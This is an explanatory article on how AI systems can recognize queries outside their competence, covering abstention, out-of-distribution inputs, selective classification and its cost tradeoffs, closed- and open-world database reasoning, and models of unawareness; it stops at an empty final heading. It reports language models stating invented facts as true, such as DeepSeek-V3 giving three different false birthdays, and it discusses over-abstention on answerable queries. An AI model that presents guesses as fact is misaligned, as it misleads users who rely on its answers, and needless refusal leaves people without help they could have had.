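# Can an AI system reliably recognize queries outside its competence?

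## What it means for a query to lie outside a system's competence

A query to an AI system may be a question typed to a chatbot, a photograph sent to an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) or a request to a database. The system's competence, or scope, is the set of queries it answers with an error rate low enough for its use. A program that reads X-rays needs a much lower error rate than one that tags holiday photographs. A system recognizes the limits of its competence if it answers queries within its competence and, for other queries, declines to answer, asks for more information or passes the query to a person. Researchers call these three responses abstention.

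How a system handles a query outside its competence depends on its boundary assumption, which is whatever its design takes for granted, stated or not, about where that competence ends. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. Its designers assumed that every picture would show food, so it has labels only for dishes. Unless someone has added a way to reject the picture, the classifier labels the face as a kind of food, and the output looks like an ordinary answer.

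### Five ways to be out of scope

A query most plainly lies outside a system's competence when it asks for a fact the system doesn't have. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example from DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which is a program that learns from a huge body of text to produce more text. They asked it for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A plausible falsehood presented as fact, like each of these dates, is called a hallucination. Facts that have changed since training also belong in this category, but they are an awkward fit because the system has an answer that used to be right.

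The selfie differs because the problem is the kind of input. Statisticians describe training data as a sample from a distribution, which specifies how often each combination of input X and correct label Y occurs. New data from the same source are in-distribution, and data from a different source are out-of-distribution, or OOD. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or calibrate a system and the data it receives in use. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the two main forms with everyday examples. Semantic shift introduces a new category, such as a bicycle shown to a system that has no category for bicycles. Covariate shift keeps the categories but changes how they look, as when a system built on daytime pictures is used at night. In the notation of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), covariate shift changes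 P(X), how often each input occurs, but not P(Y|X), the probability of each label for a given input.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are easily confused with out-of-scope ones. An input is OOD if it comes from a different source than the training data, and out of scope if the system gets it wrong. A classifier trained on daytime pictures may classify some night-time pictures correctly, and it may fail on a blurred picture from its own training source.

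Some questions can't be answered by anyone, because they are unsolved or rest on a false premise. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" as its example of a false premise. According to *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), a model that answers such a query has replaced it with a different question and answered that instead.

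Other questions can be answered only if the user provides more information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing whether language models abstain, opens with a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give after a vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned, so any definite answer would rest on a guess about the weight.

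Finally, a task may exceed the system's skill even when no information is missing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. The same question was outside one model's competence but within the other's. Some tasks, such as decrypting a message under a sound cipher without the key, are beyond every known system.

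These kinds overlap, as Kirichenko and colleagues say of their own list of six. Still, a false premise or a missing weight is a defect of the question, whichever system receives it, while a missing fact, an unfamiliar input or a lack of skill depends on the system. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction in its test. It labels defective questions in advance, but counts a sound question as beyond a model only after that model has failed it. Ren, Wang and colleagues separate the two because an unclear question calls for asking the user to clarify, while a gap in knowledge calls for a search or some other tool, and a bare "I don't know" doesn't tell the user what is needed next.

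A refusal on policy grounds does not show that a query lies outside a system's competence. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a poison may be able to give the full recipe. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), treats human values as a ground for declining, alongside the nature of the query and the model's knowledge. *AbstentionBench* covers only questions without a definite answer and leaves out policy refusals. A test of competence must also leave them out, or it would credit a system with recognizing a limit it does not have.

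### Closed and open worlds

Logic and database researchers dealt with missing facts long before chatbot developers did, and settled on two opposite conventions. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that the system cannot derive from what it stores is false. If a train timetable shows no train at 14:10, for example, passengers assume that none runs then. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the system can neither derive nor refute is unknown. Doctors read a list of known diseases this way, since a patient may have a real illness that is not on the list.

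Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, show the drawbacks of each convention with a small store of facts about Marie Curie that lists only her Polish citizenship. Under the closed-world assumption, formalized by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter, any fact missing from the store is treated as false. The store therefore correctly returns "no" when asked whether Curie was an Australian citizen. But she also held Russian and French citizenship, which the store lacks, so the same rule wrongly returns "no" for France. The open-world assumption avoids this error by returning "unknown" for both countries, but a store of purely positive facts can then never return "no". The usual compromise is a completeness statement, which declares the store complete for one named part of the world, such as the list of students Curie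 advised, so that a missing fact counts as false only there.

Machine learning has borrowed this vocabulary. Yang and colleagues write that most learned models rest on a closed-world assumption, meaning they assume that data in use will come from the same distribution as the training data. This assumption concerns which queries will arrive, whereas the database rule concerns which statements are true. Both boundary assumptions produce confident errors when they are wrong. An engineer can read a database's completeness statement and dispute it, but the food classifier's assumption is unwritten and follows from the choice of training pictures.

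### Two kinds of mistake

Studies differ on what counts as abstention. Wen and colleagues define it as refusal to answer but allow for a spectrum, from "I don't know" to an answer with a warning. They do not count a reply that merely reframes the question. Under the grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, a reply that points out a false premise and then answers a corrected version counts as abstention. Two tests may therefore yield different abstention rates for identical behaviour.

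Once a definition is fixed, the remaining work is counting. Suppose a system would get 70 of 100 queries right and 30 wrong if it had to answer them all. The table shows four ways of running this system, with invented numbers.

| Setting | Right answers | Wrong answers | Errors avoided by abstaining | Right answers lost by abstaining | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 30% |
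| Cautious | 60 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 75% | 20% |
| Strict | 38 | 2 | 28 | 32 | 40% | 5% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0% | undefined |

Coverage is the share of queries that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, so the cautious setting has a selective risk of 15 out of 75, or 20%. Over-abstention means declining queries that the system would have answered correctly, and the cautious setting declines 10 of 70 such queries. Testers can observe coverage directly, but to measure over-abstention they must also make the system answer the queries it declined. Many tests skip this step and count every abstention on an answerable question as over-abstention, even when the system would have been wrong.

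El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define coverage and selective risk in general form. A selection function g(x) equals 1 if the system answers query x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of g over the distribution of queries, and selective risk is the average loss on accepted queries, E[loss × g] divided by coverage. They also point out that a system can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting every query, as in the bottom row of the table, though such a system is useless. A low error count is therefore not evidence of recognition unless we also know how many good answers the system withheld to achieve it.

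Looking only at right answers is the opposite mistake. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 99, getting 24 right and 75 wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48, getting 22 right and 26 wrong. The older model got slightly more right, but its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, was 76%, compared with 54% for the newer model. Even 54% suggests that the newer model often fails to recognize questions outside its competence.

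### When answering pays

Which row of the table is best depends on what an error costs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, work with a simple score, which they also propose to state openly to the model: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong one. Let p be the chance that the answer is right. The expected score for answering is then

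p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Answering pays if this exceeds the 0 points for abstaining, that is, if p + pL > L, or

p > L / (1 + L).

For L = 3 the threshold is 3/4, so the system should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The threshold is 50% for L = 1 and 90% for L = 9. With no penalty (L = 0) it falls to zero, and any guess is better than not answering. In the table, answering everything scores highest at L = 0, with 70 points. At L = 1 the cautious setting leads with 45 points, against 40 for answering everything. At L = 3 the strict setting leads with 32, and answering everything scores −20. The right L depends on how the system is used. Kalai and colleagues remark that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented load limit for a lift.

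C. K. Chow published a version of this rule in 1970. It assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and c to a rejection, and the system answers only if the probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8. This is the rule above with L = 4.

The weak point of Chow's rule is that it needs p, the chance that the system is competent on this query, which is the very thing in doubt. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold p falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* observes, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore goes a little too far in objecting that the rule is optimal only given exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.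 But an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold leads to the wrong decision. A system that reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time will answer at L = 3 and lose 0.6 points per query on average.

Estimates of p are useful when they are calibrated and also distinguish between queries. They are calibrated when stated confidence matches how often the system is right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Using the threshold at face value requires calibration, but calibration is not enough. A system that assigned 70% to each of the 100 queries above would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell one query from another, and at L = 3 it would abstain on all of them.

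The missing property is ranking, which is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases accepted against the share of negative cases accepted as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. In the example, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. The constant "70%" ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance, while a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. A detector with an AUROC of 1 may still be badly calibrated. Its scores rank every positive case above every negative one, but finding the threshold that separates them requires further cases with known answers.

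### Three meanings of "reliably"

Whether a system can reliably recognize its limits depends on what "reliably" means. The strictest meaning is that every answer the system gives is correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the learned version of this perfect learning, in which a classifier never errs on the inputs it accepts. A complete and current timetable comes close to the same standard without learning. A guarantee about every query holds even if the mix of queries changes, but only while its premises are true. If the railway revises its schedule, the old timetable gives wrong answers with no sign that they are wrong.

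Most engineering aims at something weaker, which is being right at a stated rate on average. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) takes a trained classifier and a target risk, then chooses which inputs to accept so that selective risk stays within the target with high probability and coverage is as large as possible. A target of 2% allows 20 errors in 1,000 answers, but the errors don't have to be spread evenly, so all 20 could involve the same rare disease.

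Many users, probably without noticing, expect a third thing, namely that the stated rate will persist after conditions change. That expectation can fail even when the system stays the same. The cautious setting in the table answers six in seven of the queries it would get right and half of those it would get wrong. If the share of queries it would get wrong rises from 30 in 100 to 58, the same behaviour produces 36 right answers and 29 wrong ones per 100 queries, and selective risk rises from 20% to 45%.

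## What logic guarantees under closed and open worlds

Logic can deliver the strictest kind of reliability, in which every answer is correct, but only if the stated premises hold. For a database, the most important premise concerns the facts it doesn't contain. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) turned the closed-world assumption into a rule a computer can apply. The rule covers basic positive facts about named objects, such as "Air Canada flight 203 connects Toronto and Vancouver". If the system cannot prove such a fact from the database, it assumes the fact is false.

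In symbols, let DB be the database, let A stand for any basic positive fact, and read ⊬ as "does not prove". The rule adds to DB the set

{ ¬A : DB ⊬ A }

and the system answers queries from the enlarged collection. The condition is "does not prove" and not "does not contain" because a database may hold general rules as well as rows, and a fact missing from the rows may still follow from the rules.

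### A flight database with a missing row

An invented database lists five cities (Toronto, Vancouver, Boston, Paris and Toulouse) and three flights: Toronto to Vancouver, Vancouver to Boston, and Boston to Paris. Its one rule is that a traveller can get from x to z if a flight goes from x to z, or if a flight goes from x to some city y and the traveller can get from y to z. Suppose these are also the only flights between the five cities in reality.

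These cities form 20 pairs of origin and destination. The system can prove that the journey is possible for six of them, including Toronto to Paris with two changes. It cannot prove this for the other 14, such as Vancouver to Toulouse, so it returns "no" for them, and all 20 answers are right.

If the table loses its row for Vancouver to Boston but the flight still operates, the answer to "Can a traveller get from Vancouver to Boston?" changes from "yes" to "no". The answers for Vancouver to Paris, Toronto to Boston and Toronto to Paris change too, because those journeys use the same flight. These four false answers look exactly like the 14 true "no"s. Coverage is still 100%, but selective risk rises from zero to 20%.

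Reiter wrote that the convention presumes total knowledge of the domain, and that a designer who is unsure whether a particular teacher teaches a particular student may not use it. He thought the assumption was warranted in most applications, and he wanted it because storing every false fact may be unfeasible. In his example of four teachers and three students, four teacher–student pairs are true and eight are false, and in a real database the false facts outnumber the true ones by far more. Under Reiter's rule, the system doesn't need to store the false facts. To find who does not teach a student, it looks up who provably does and removes them from the list of teachers.

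### When the rule contradicts itself

Suppose a database records only that the evening flight lands at Heathrow or at Gatwick. The database entails neither "Heathrow" nor "Gatwick" on its own, so the rule adds "not Heathrow" and "not Gatwick". These additions together contradict the original record. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the system could also prove that the flight lands in Toulouse.

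Reiter proves that every minimal answer under the closed-world assumption is definite, so it cannot be an either-or statement, which is the natural way to record partial ignorance. Without the assumption, a query over the same data can return "Heathrow or Gatwick". Image classifiers that spread all their probability over known labels have a related problem, since they assign no probability to "none of these".

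Reiter proves that a consistent Horn database stays consistent under his rule, so the contradiction cannot arise there. Each statement in a Horn database has at most one positive part. This allows plain facts, if-then rules with a single conclusion, and prohibitions such as "no flight is both domestic and international", but not "Heathrow or Gatwick".

To see why, imagine a world in which exactly the provable facts are true. Every if-then rule holds there, because if its conditions are provable, so is its conclusion. Every prohibition holds too, because a violation would mean that the forbidden combination was provable and the database was inconsistent before any denials were added. This world therefore satisfies both the database and all the added denials, so they cannot contradict one another. The argument fails for "Heathrow or Gatwick" because neither half is provable, so the statement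 is false in a world containing only provable facts.

A consistent database can still give wrong answers. The flight database, which is a Horn database, remains consistent after the deletion but gives four wrong answers. Reiter also shows that prohibitions have no effect on the answers from a consistent Horn database. If an airline employee checks and enters "no flight goes from Vancouver to Toulouse", the answer is "no", as it was before. The user therefore can't tell a fact that somebody has ruled out from one that nobody entered.

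### Negation as failure

Programmers implement the rule through negation as failure, which Reiter links to the programming languages PLANNER and PROLOG. The program tries to prove A, and if every attempt fails, it concludes "not A". The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* illustrates this with the wiring of a house. The user lists only the switches that are up and the circuit breakers that are broken, and the program concludes that every other switch is down and every other breaker is fine. This saves typing, but it works only if the unlisted switches are actually down and not just unchecked.

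The textbook explains the logic behind the procedure with a construction called Clark's completion. Suppose a program has the rules "a if b₁", "a if b₂" and so on up to "a if bₙ". Taken alone, these say when a is true but never when it is false. The completion replaces them with

a ↔ b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ … ∨ bₙ

which reads "a is true if and only if at least one of the b's is true". The listed rules then cover every case in which a holds, and a statement with no rules at all is false.

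Conclusions reached this way are provisional. In another of the textbook's examples, a program that helps people buy holidays infers that a resort is away from the beach because it has no information to the contrary. The user sees an ordinary answer until somebody adds that the resort is on the beach, and the program then withdraws the conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because new information can remove conclusions as well as add them.

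The procedure also does not always match Reiter's rule. Given only the rule "p if p", a program that tries to prove p loops forever. Reiter's rule denies p because there is no proof of it, but negation as failure never reaches an answer. The rule "a if not a" is worse, because its completion states that a is true exactly when it is false. Both problems disappear if designers can number the statements so that each rule's conditions have lower numbers than its conclusion. The completion is then consistent and gives every statement exactly one truth value, so the answer is never "unknown".

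### What the open world protects against, and what it costs

Under the open-world assumption, the deleted row does much less damage. The four affected journeys change from "yes" to "unknown", and the 14 impossible ones were already "unknown". Coverage falls from six answers in 20 to two, with no errors before or after. However, the open-world assumption only protects against errors caused by missing facts. If someone enters a flight that doesn't exist, both assumptions produce the same false "yes".

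Under an open-world reading, a store of positive facts can never settle a universal question. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, met this difficulty when they built XII, a planning program for a "softbot", or software robot, that carries out tasks by issuing UNIX commands. One such task is to write-protect all the files in the directory /tex. However many files the softbot has found and protected, its stored facts don't rule out another one.

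A softbot that doesn't know whether its information is complete keeps checking. Golden and colleagues describe one looking for an Alaska Airlines ticket from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. It contacts the airline, which has none. Unless the softbot knows that the airline's list of its own flights is complete, it must also try travel agents, perhaps calling the same agency several times under different directory entries. In a typical file search, their softbot unnecessarily listed directories 16 times and looked up its current directory 6 times.

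### Local closed worlds

Golden and colleagues solved both problems by closing the world in some places only. Their planner keeps two stores. The first, M, contains facts about the world, each marked true or false. The second, L, contains completeness statements, written LCW(Φ) for "local closed-world information about Φ", where Φ is a pattern with blanks, such as "file f is in directory /tex". The formal condition is that LCW(Φ) holds if, for every way θ of filling the blanks,

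if Φθ is true in the world, then M contains Φθ.

To determine whether a fact is true, the planner first looks in M. If the fact is there, the planner returns its stored truth value. If not, the planner checks whether L implies that M is complete for facts of that kind. If so, it answers "false", because M would contain the fact if it were true. Otherwise, it answers "unknown".

The softbot acquires most completeness statements by running commands that inspect its environment. The UNIX command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory, so after running it on /tex the planner records the files in M and adds the statement "M contains all files in /tex" to L. That one entry replaces an endless list of facts stating that particular files are not in /tex. The planner can also combine entries. If it knows all the files in /tex and all the files owned by Smith, it can list Smith's files in /tex without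 running another command.

In the flight example, suppose the airline guarantees complete data only for flights leaving Boston and Paris. The only flight from Boston goes to Paris and none leaves Paris, so the system can rule out seven of the 20 journeys. The table shows the situation after the Vancouver–Boston row is deleted. Its last line adds the false statement that the data for Vancouver are also complete.

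| Boundary assumption | Right "yes" | Right "no" | False "no" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | 2 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Open world | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Complete for Boston and Paris (true) | 2 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| Complete for Boston, Paris and Vancouver (false) | 2 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The false statement raises coverage from 9 to 13 journeys, which looks like an improvement if you count only answers. Two of the four new answers are right, but the other two wrongly say that a traveller cannot get from Vancouver to Boston or to Paris.

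Completeness statements can also stop being true when the world changes. Golden and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. Compressing a file makes its length unknown, so the planner no longer has the length of every file in that directory. Moving a file of unknown length into the directory has the same effect. Moving a file out does not, because the planner still has the length of every remaining file. An action may also create completeness. After deleting everything in /tex, the planner has complete information about the directory's contents, even if it didn't before.

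This bookkeeping covers only changes that the planner learns about. Golden and colleagues assume that the planner's information is correct and that no hidden outside event makes it out of date. They add that the softbot relaxes this assumption by giving its beliefs expiry dates and recovering from errors caused by stale information.

### What the softbot gained

In *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning*, Etzioni, Golden and Weld (1997) found that a closed-world inference took about 2 milliseconds on average and an update about 1.2 milliseconds. Their method made over 99% of the desired inferences and cut the number of actions the softbot executed by a factor of one hundred.

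The method is sound because it never draws a conclusion that its premises don't support, but incomplete because it sometimes returns "unknown" when the premises justify a "no". The 99% figure puts a small upper bound on this form of over-abstention.

The size of the saving depends on the tasks. In the 1994 experiments, the softbot attempted 22 problems, 13 of them solvable. It executed 55 steps with completeness statements and 724 without them, a thirteenfold difference, even though it ran out of time on eight problems without them. On a second set of 14 problems, all solvable, it executed 55 steps with the statements and 140 without. Completeness statements seem to help most when the thing sought does not exist, because they let the softbot stop searching once it has seen everything.

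Later researchers removed some of the limits. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, 2000) gives a sound and complete method that allows exceptions in completeness statements and runs in time polynomial in the size of the database. In one example, a drone's camera scans a region, and the system assumes that the drone has seen every moving vehicle there except grey ones. If a blue car is moving in the region, the system concludes that the drone has seen it. It returns "unknown" for a grey car, a car that may not be moving, or a car outside the region. The method does not handle updates. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2006) supports updates with sound and complete reasoning, even when the set of objects is unknown or infinite.

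### Estimating completeness in large knowledge bases

A softbot can list a directory, but nobody can list the world's scientists with a single command. For large stores of facts such as Wikidata, completeness usually has to come from people or from statistics. Razniewski and colleagues define it by comparing the available knowledge base K with an ideal one, Kⁱ, that holds every true statement in the domain. If σ is a selection such as "all awards won by Marie Curie", then K is complete for σ when

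σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ).

Recall is the fraction of true answers that the store lists. If Curie won 37 awards and the store lists two, its recall is about 5%. The definition requires a definite set of true answers, which some relations lack. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether his going for walks also counted as a hobby, so no list of his hobbies can be complete in this sense.

The simplest automatic rule, the partial completeness assumption, treats a list as complete if the store has at least one value for that person and relation, and draws no conclusion if it has none. The rule often holds, but it fails for Curie's citizenships because it would treat the single Polish entry as the full list.

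Other methods estimate how much is missing. Biologists count the fish in a pond by marking a first catch, releasing it and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. If they marked 7 fish and 40% of the second catch is marked, the pond holds about 17. A related estimator for Wikidata treats each edit as a random draw from the real world. Let D be the number of entries in a class, n the number of entries that editors touched in some period, and f₁ the number they touched exactly once. The estimated true total is

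D / (1 − f₁/n).

With 200 entries, 100 of them touched and 20 touched only once, the estimate is 200 / 0.8 = 250. Many entries seen only once suggest that more are still missing. Estimators of this kind converged to the true number for five of the eight classes tested. They depend on edits resembling random draws, and one contributor who adds many new entries at once can push the estimate too high.

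Another approach learns from several weak signals, such as whether a person is well known or whether the list has stopped growing. Razniewski and colleagues report that combining these signals gives F1 scores of 90–100% on nine of ten relations. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found.) The exception was the spouse relation, where it remains hard to predict whether the store is missing a spouse.

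Such estimates are useful for deciding where to send human editors, but they are a poor basis for answering "no" about a particular fact, since an estimate that 50 entries are missing doesn't identify which 50. Closing the world anyway can be very risky. One project extracted from text the number of children of 86,200 people in Wikidata and found that Wikidata listed all the children of only 2.65% of them. For nearly everyone else, Reiter's rule would wrongly deny that at least one child exists.

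### Where the guarantee ends

If the stored facts and the completeness statements are true, every answer from a sound method is true. But the system cannot verify the completeness statements through internal computation alone. For example, suppose a plane flies from Vancouver to Boston in one world and none does in another, but in both worlds the database has no row for such a flight and contains a statement that its Vancouver data are complete. A procedure that reads only the database must return the same answer in both worlds, so if it answers at all, it is wrong in one of them.

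The check must therefore come from outside, through a person or a sensor, and the same question arises about the sensor. XII treats a directory listing as complete because its designers described "ls -a" as reporting every file. De Giacomo and Levesque show in *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning* that sensing at the right moments can reduce open-world reasoning to the simpler closed-world kind. This requires less computation, but the system still depends on what the sensors report.

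A program can detect some inconsistencies using only the database. If the list of Curie's citizenships is marked complete and has one entry, but the database elsewhere records that she held three, the program can flag the conflict. It can do so only because somebody entered the number three. The database has no such record of the deleted flight, so a program can't detect that the flight is missing.

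### Not knowing that one does not know

Within its own vocabulary, a system with true completeness statements recognizes its limits well. It can look up any query it can express, and it returns "unknown" when it lacks the answer. This corresponds to what logicians call negative introspection, the principle that anyone who does not know something knows that they do not know it.

People often violate this principle. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of someone who has a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations forbid the driveway where they want it. This person doesn't know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say they know they don't know, because the possibility has never crossed their mind. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, distinguishes this lack of conception from a lack of information.

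Economists usually model knowledge with a set Ω of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event E is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. In each state ω the agent considers some set of states P(ω) possible, and the agent knows E if E holds in all of them:

K(E) = { ω : P(ω) ⊆ E }.

Writing ¬E for the states outside E, negative introspection requires that every state in ¬K(E) also lie in K(¬K(E)).

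Dekel and colleagues first show how a model can break this requirement. Dr Watson is in a house where the dog barks at human intruders and the cat howls at dogs. In state a there is a human intruder, in state b a dog, and in state c nobody. Watson recognizes a and b from the noise. In state c he hears nothing and fails to draw the conclusion that nobody came, so he still considers all three states possible. In c he doesn't know that there is a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because one of the states he considers possible is a, in which he would know. This looks like a model of unawareness, but Dekel and colleagues prove that it cannot be a satisfactory one. They write U(E) for the states in which the agent is unaware of E and lay down three requirements:

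- An agent who is unaware of E does not know E and does not know that they don't know it: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
- An agent never knows that they are unaware of a specific event: K(U(E)) = ∅.
- An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

Watson fails the third. In state c he counts as unaware of a human intruder and yet aware of that very unawareness. To these requirements Dekel and colleagues add a standard property of knowledge called necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, by which the agent always knows whatever is true in every state. The proof then takes one line:

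U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

The first step uses the third requirement, and the second step applies the first requirement to the event U(E). The second requirement makes K(U(E)) empty, so its complement is Ω, and by necessitation the agent always knows Ω. The agent is therefore never unaware of anything. Replacing necessitation with another standard property, that an agent who knows an event also knows whatever it implies, does not solve the problem, because an agent who is unaware of one thing then knows nothing.

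Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the model's states, which serve both as the modeller's descriptions of the world and as the agent's own. But a home builder who has never thought of driveway regulations has no description of the world that specifies whether they exist.

Their critics accept the proof but dispute how much it excludes. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that the proof requires the three conditions to hold in every state, including states included only to represent what the agent considers possible. They construct a three-state model in which the conditions hold in the state representing the real situation, and the agent is unaware of something in that state. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, objects instead to necessitation, arguing that an agent with real unawareness violates it anyway.

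Fritz and Lederman's objection seems right, but they also prove a new impossibility result that needs assumptions only about the real state. If anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of p and of q, and anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, then in a standard model an agent who is aware of anything is aware of everything. Fritz and Lederman distinguish senses of "aware" and argue that the assumption about "p and q" fails for some of them, so a standard model may still suit a detective who isn't attending to a silent dog. Someone who lacks the concept of a computer may need a different kind of model.

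Several richer models do represent unawareness. Schipper illustrates them with the sale of a firm, where the owner has thought of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible innovation, and the buyer the reverse. One approach gives each of them a separate, less detailed set of states, so the owner's states leave out the innovation. Only the modeller's states include both. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) likewise uses partial descriptions of the world, some more specific than others. In these models, only an outsider can see what is missing from the agent's view.

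A direct question can remove this kind of unawareness. Dekel and colleagues mention a doctor 50 years earlier who did not foresee a disease like AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known at once that she didn't know. A system that answers queries is often in her position, because the query names the unfamiliar thing. But the person building the house asks only where the driveway should go. Nobody mentions the regulations, so the answer may be wrong even though every word of the question was familiar.

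## What learning theory guarantees about abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A learned classifier works from a finite set of labelled examples, not a list of facts that a designer could declare complete. Whether it should answer or abstain on a new input depends on how the pattern in those examples continues beyond them, and every guarantee in learning theory rests on an assumption about how it does.

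Chow's rule, which answers only if the probability of being right exceeds 1 − c, relies on the strongest assumption. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that Chow took the underlying distributions to be fully known, so the designer has the true probability of each label for every input. The rule is then optimal, in that no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer queries. Chow's paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different values of c. For example, suppose lowering c from 0.3 to 0.2 makes the system reject another 10 queries in 100. Each of these had a 20–30% chance of a wrong answer, so together they contributed two to three errors per 100 queries. Adding up the errors from all such steps gives the total error rate without checking any answers.

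Neither result holds when the probabilities are only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. These thresholds can compensate for estimates that are too high for one class, but they can't help with an input unlike anything in the training data, because there is no data from which to estimate its probabilities.

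### Answering only where all fitting rules agree

El-Yaniv and Wiener's perfect selective classification needs no probabilities, but it assumes that the correct labels follow some rule in a class the designer specified in advance. The learner keeps every rule in the class that labels all the training examples correctly and answers a query only if all these rules give it the same label.

For example, suppose the training inputs are 0.1 and 0.3, both negative, and 0.6 and 0.9, both positive, and the query is x = 5. If the designer assumes a threshold rule ("positive from t upwards"), the thresholds that fit the data lie above 0.3 and no higher than 0.6. All of them classify 5 as positive, so the learner answers "positive" with certainty. If the designer also allows intervals ("positive from a to b, negative elsewhere"), then [0.5, 1] and [0.5, 10] both fit the data but disagree at 5, so the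 learner abstains.

Now suppose the true rule is the interval [0.5, 2], but the designer assumed a threshold. The learner still answers "positive" at 5, wrongly. More training data between 0 and 1 would not expose the mistake, because the interval and a threshold at 0.5 give the same label to every number in that range. Someone who had observed water only between −20°C and 50°C could make the same kind of mistake by concluding that it is liquid at 300°C.

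If the class contains the true rule, as assumed, the method never errs, because whenever all the fitting rules agree, the true rule is among them. This argument doesn't depend on where the query came from, so it covers out-of-distribution queries too. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no method with the same guarantee can answer more queries. If a method answers where two fitting rules disagree, the true rule may be the one that contradicts its answer, since either rule could have produced the training data.

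How often the learner answers is a separate matter, and here the source of the queries does count. For a class of N rules and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

provided that the queries come from the same distribution as the training data. With 100 rules and δ = 0.05, coverage is at least 93% after 1,000 examples and 99% after 10,000. The corresponding result for ordinary learning, which allows errors but no abstention, has ln N in place of N, so certainty becomes expensive when the class is large.

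A learner choosing from an infinite class of rules may have no coverage at all. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case where the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line between them. Any new point on an arc sticks out slightly past the training points, so some line that fits the training data separates it from its neighbours. The learner therefore abstains on every new query, however many examples it has seen, even though the data distribution has not changed. If the inputs instead come from a finite mixture of Gaussian distributions, the learner does have guaranteed coverage.

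The method also requires noise-free labels, since a single mislabelled example may leave no rule in the class that fits the data. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, relax this requirement. Under a technical condition on the noise, their learner performs as well as the best rule in the class on the queries it answers, and the share it rejects shrinks as the data grow. This does not guarantee accurate answers, because even the best rule in a badly chosen class may be poor.

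### Learning with a sample of the test inputs

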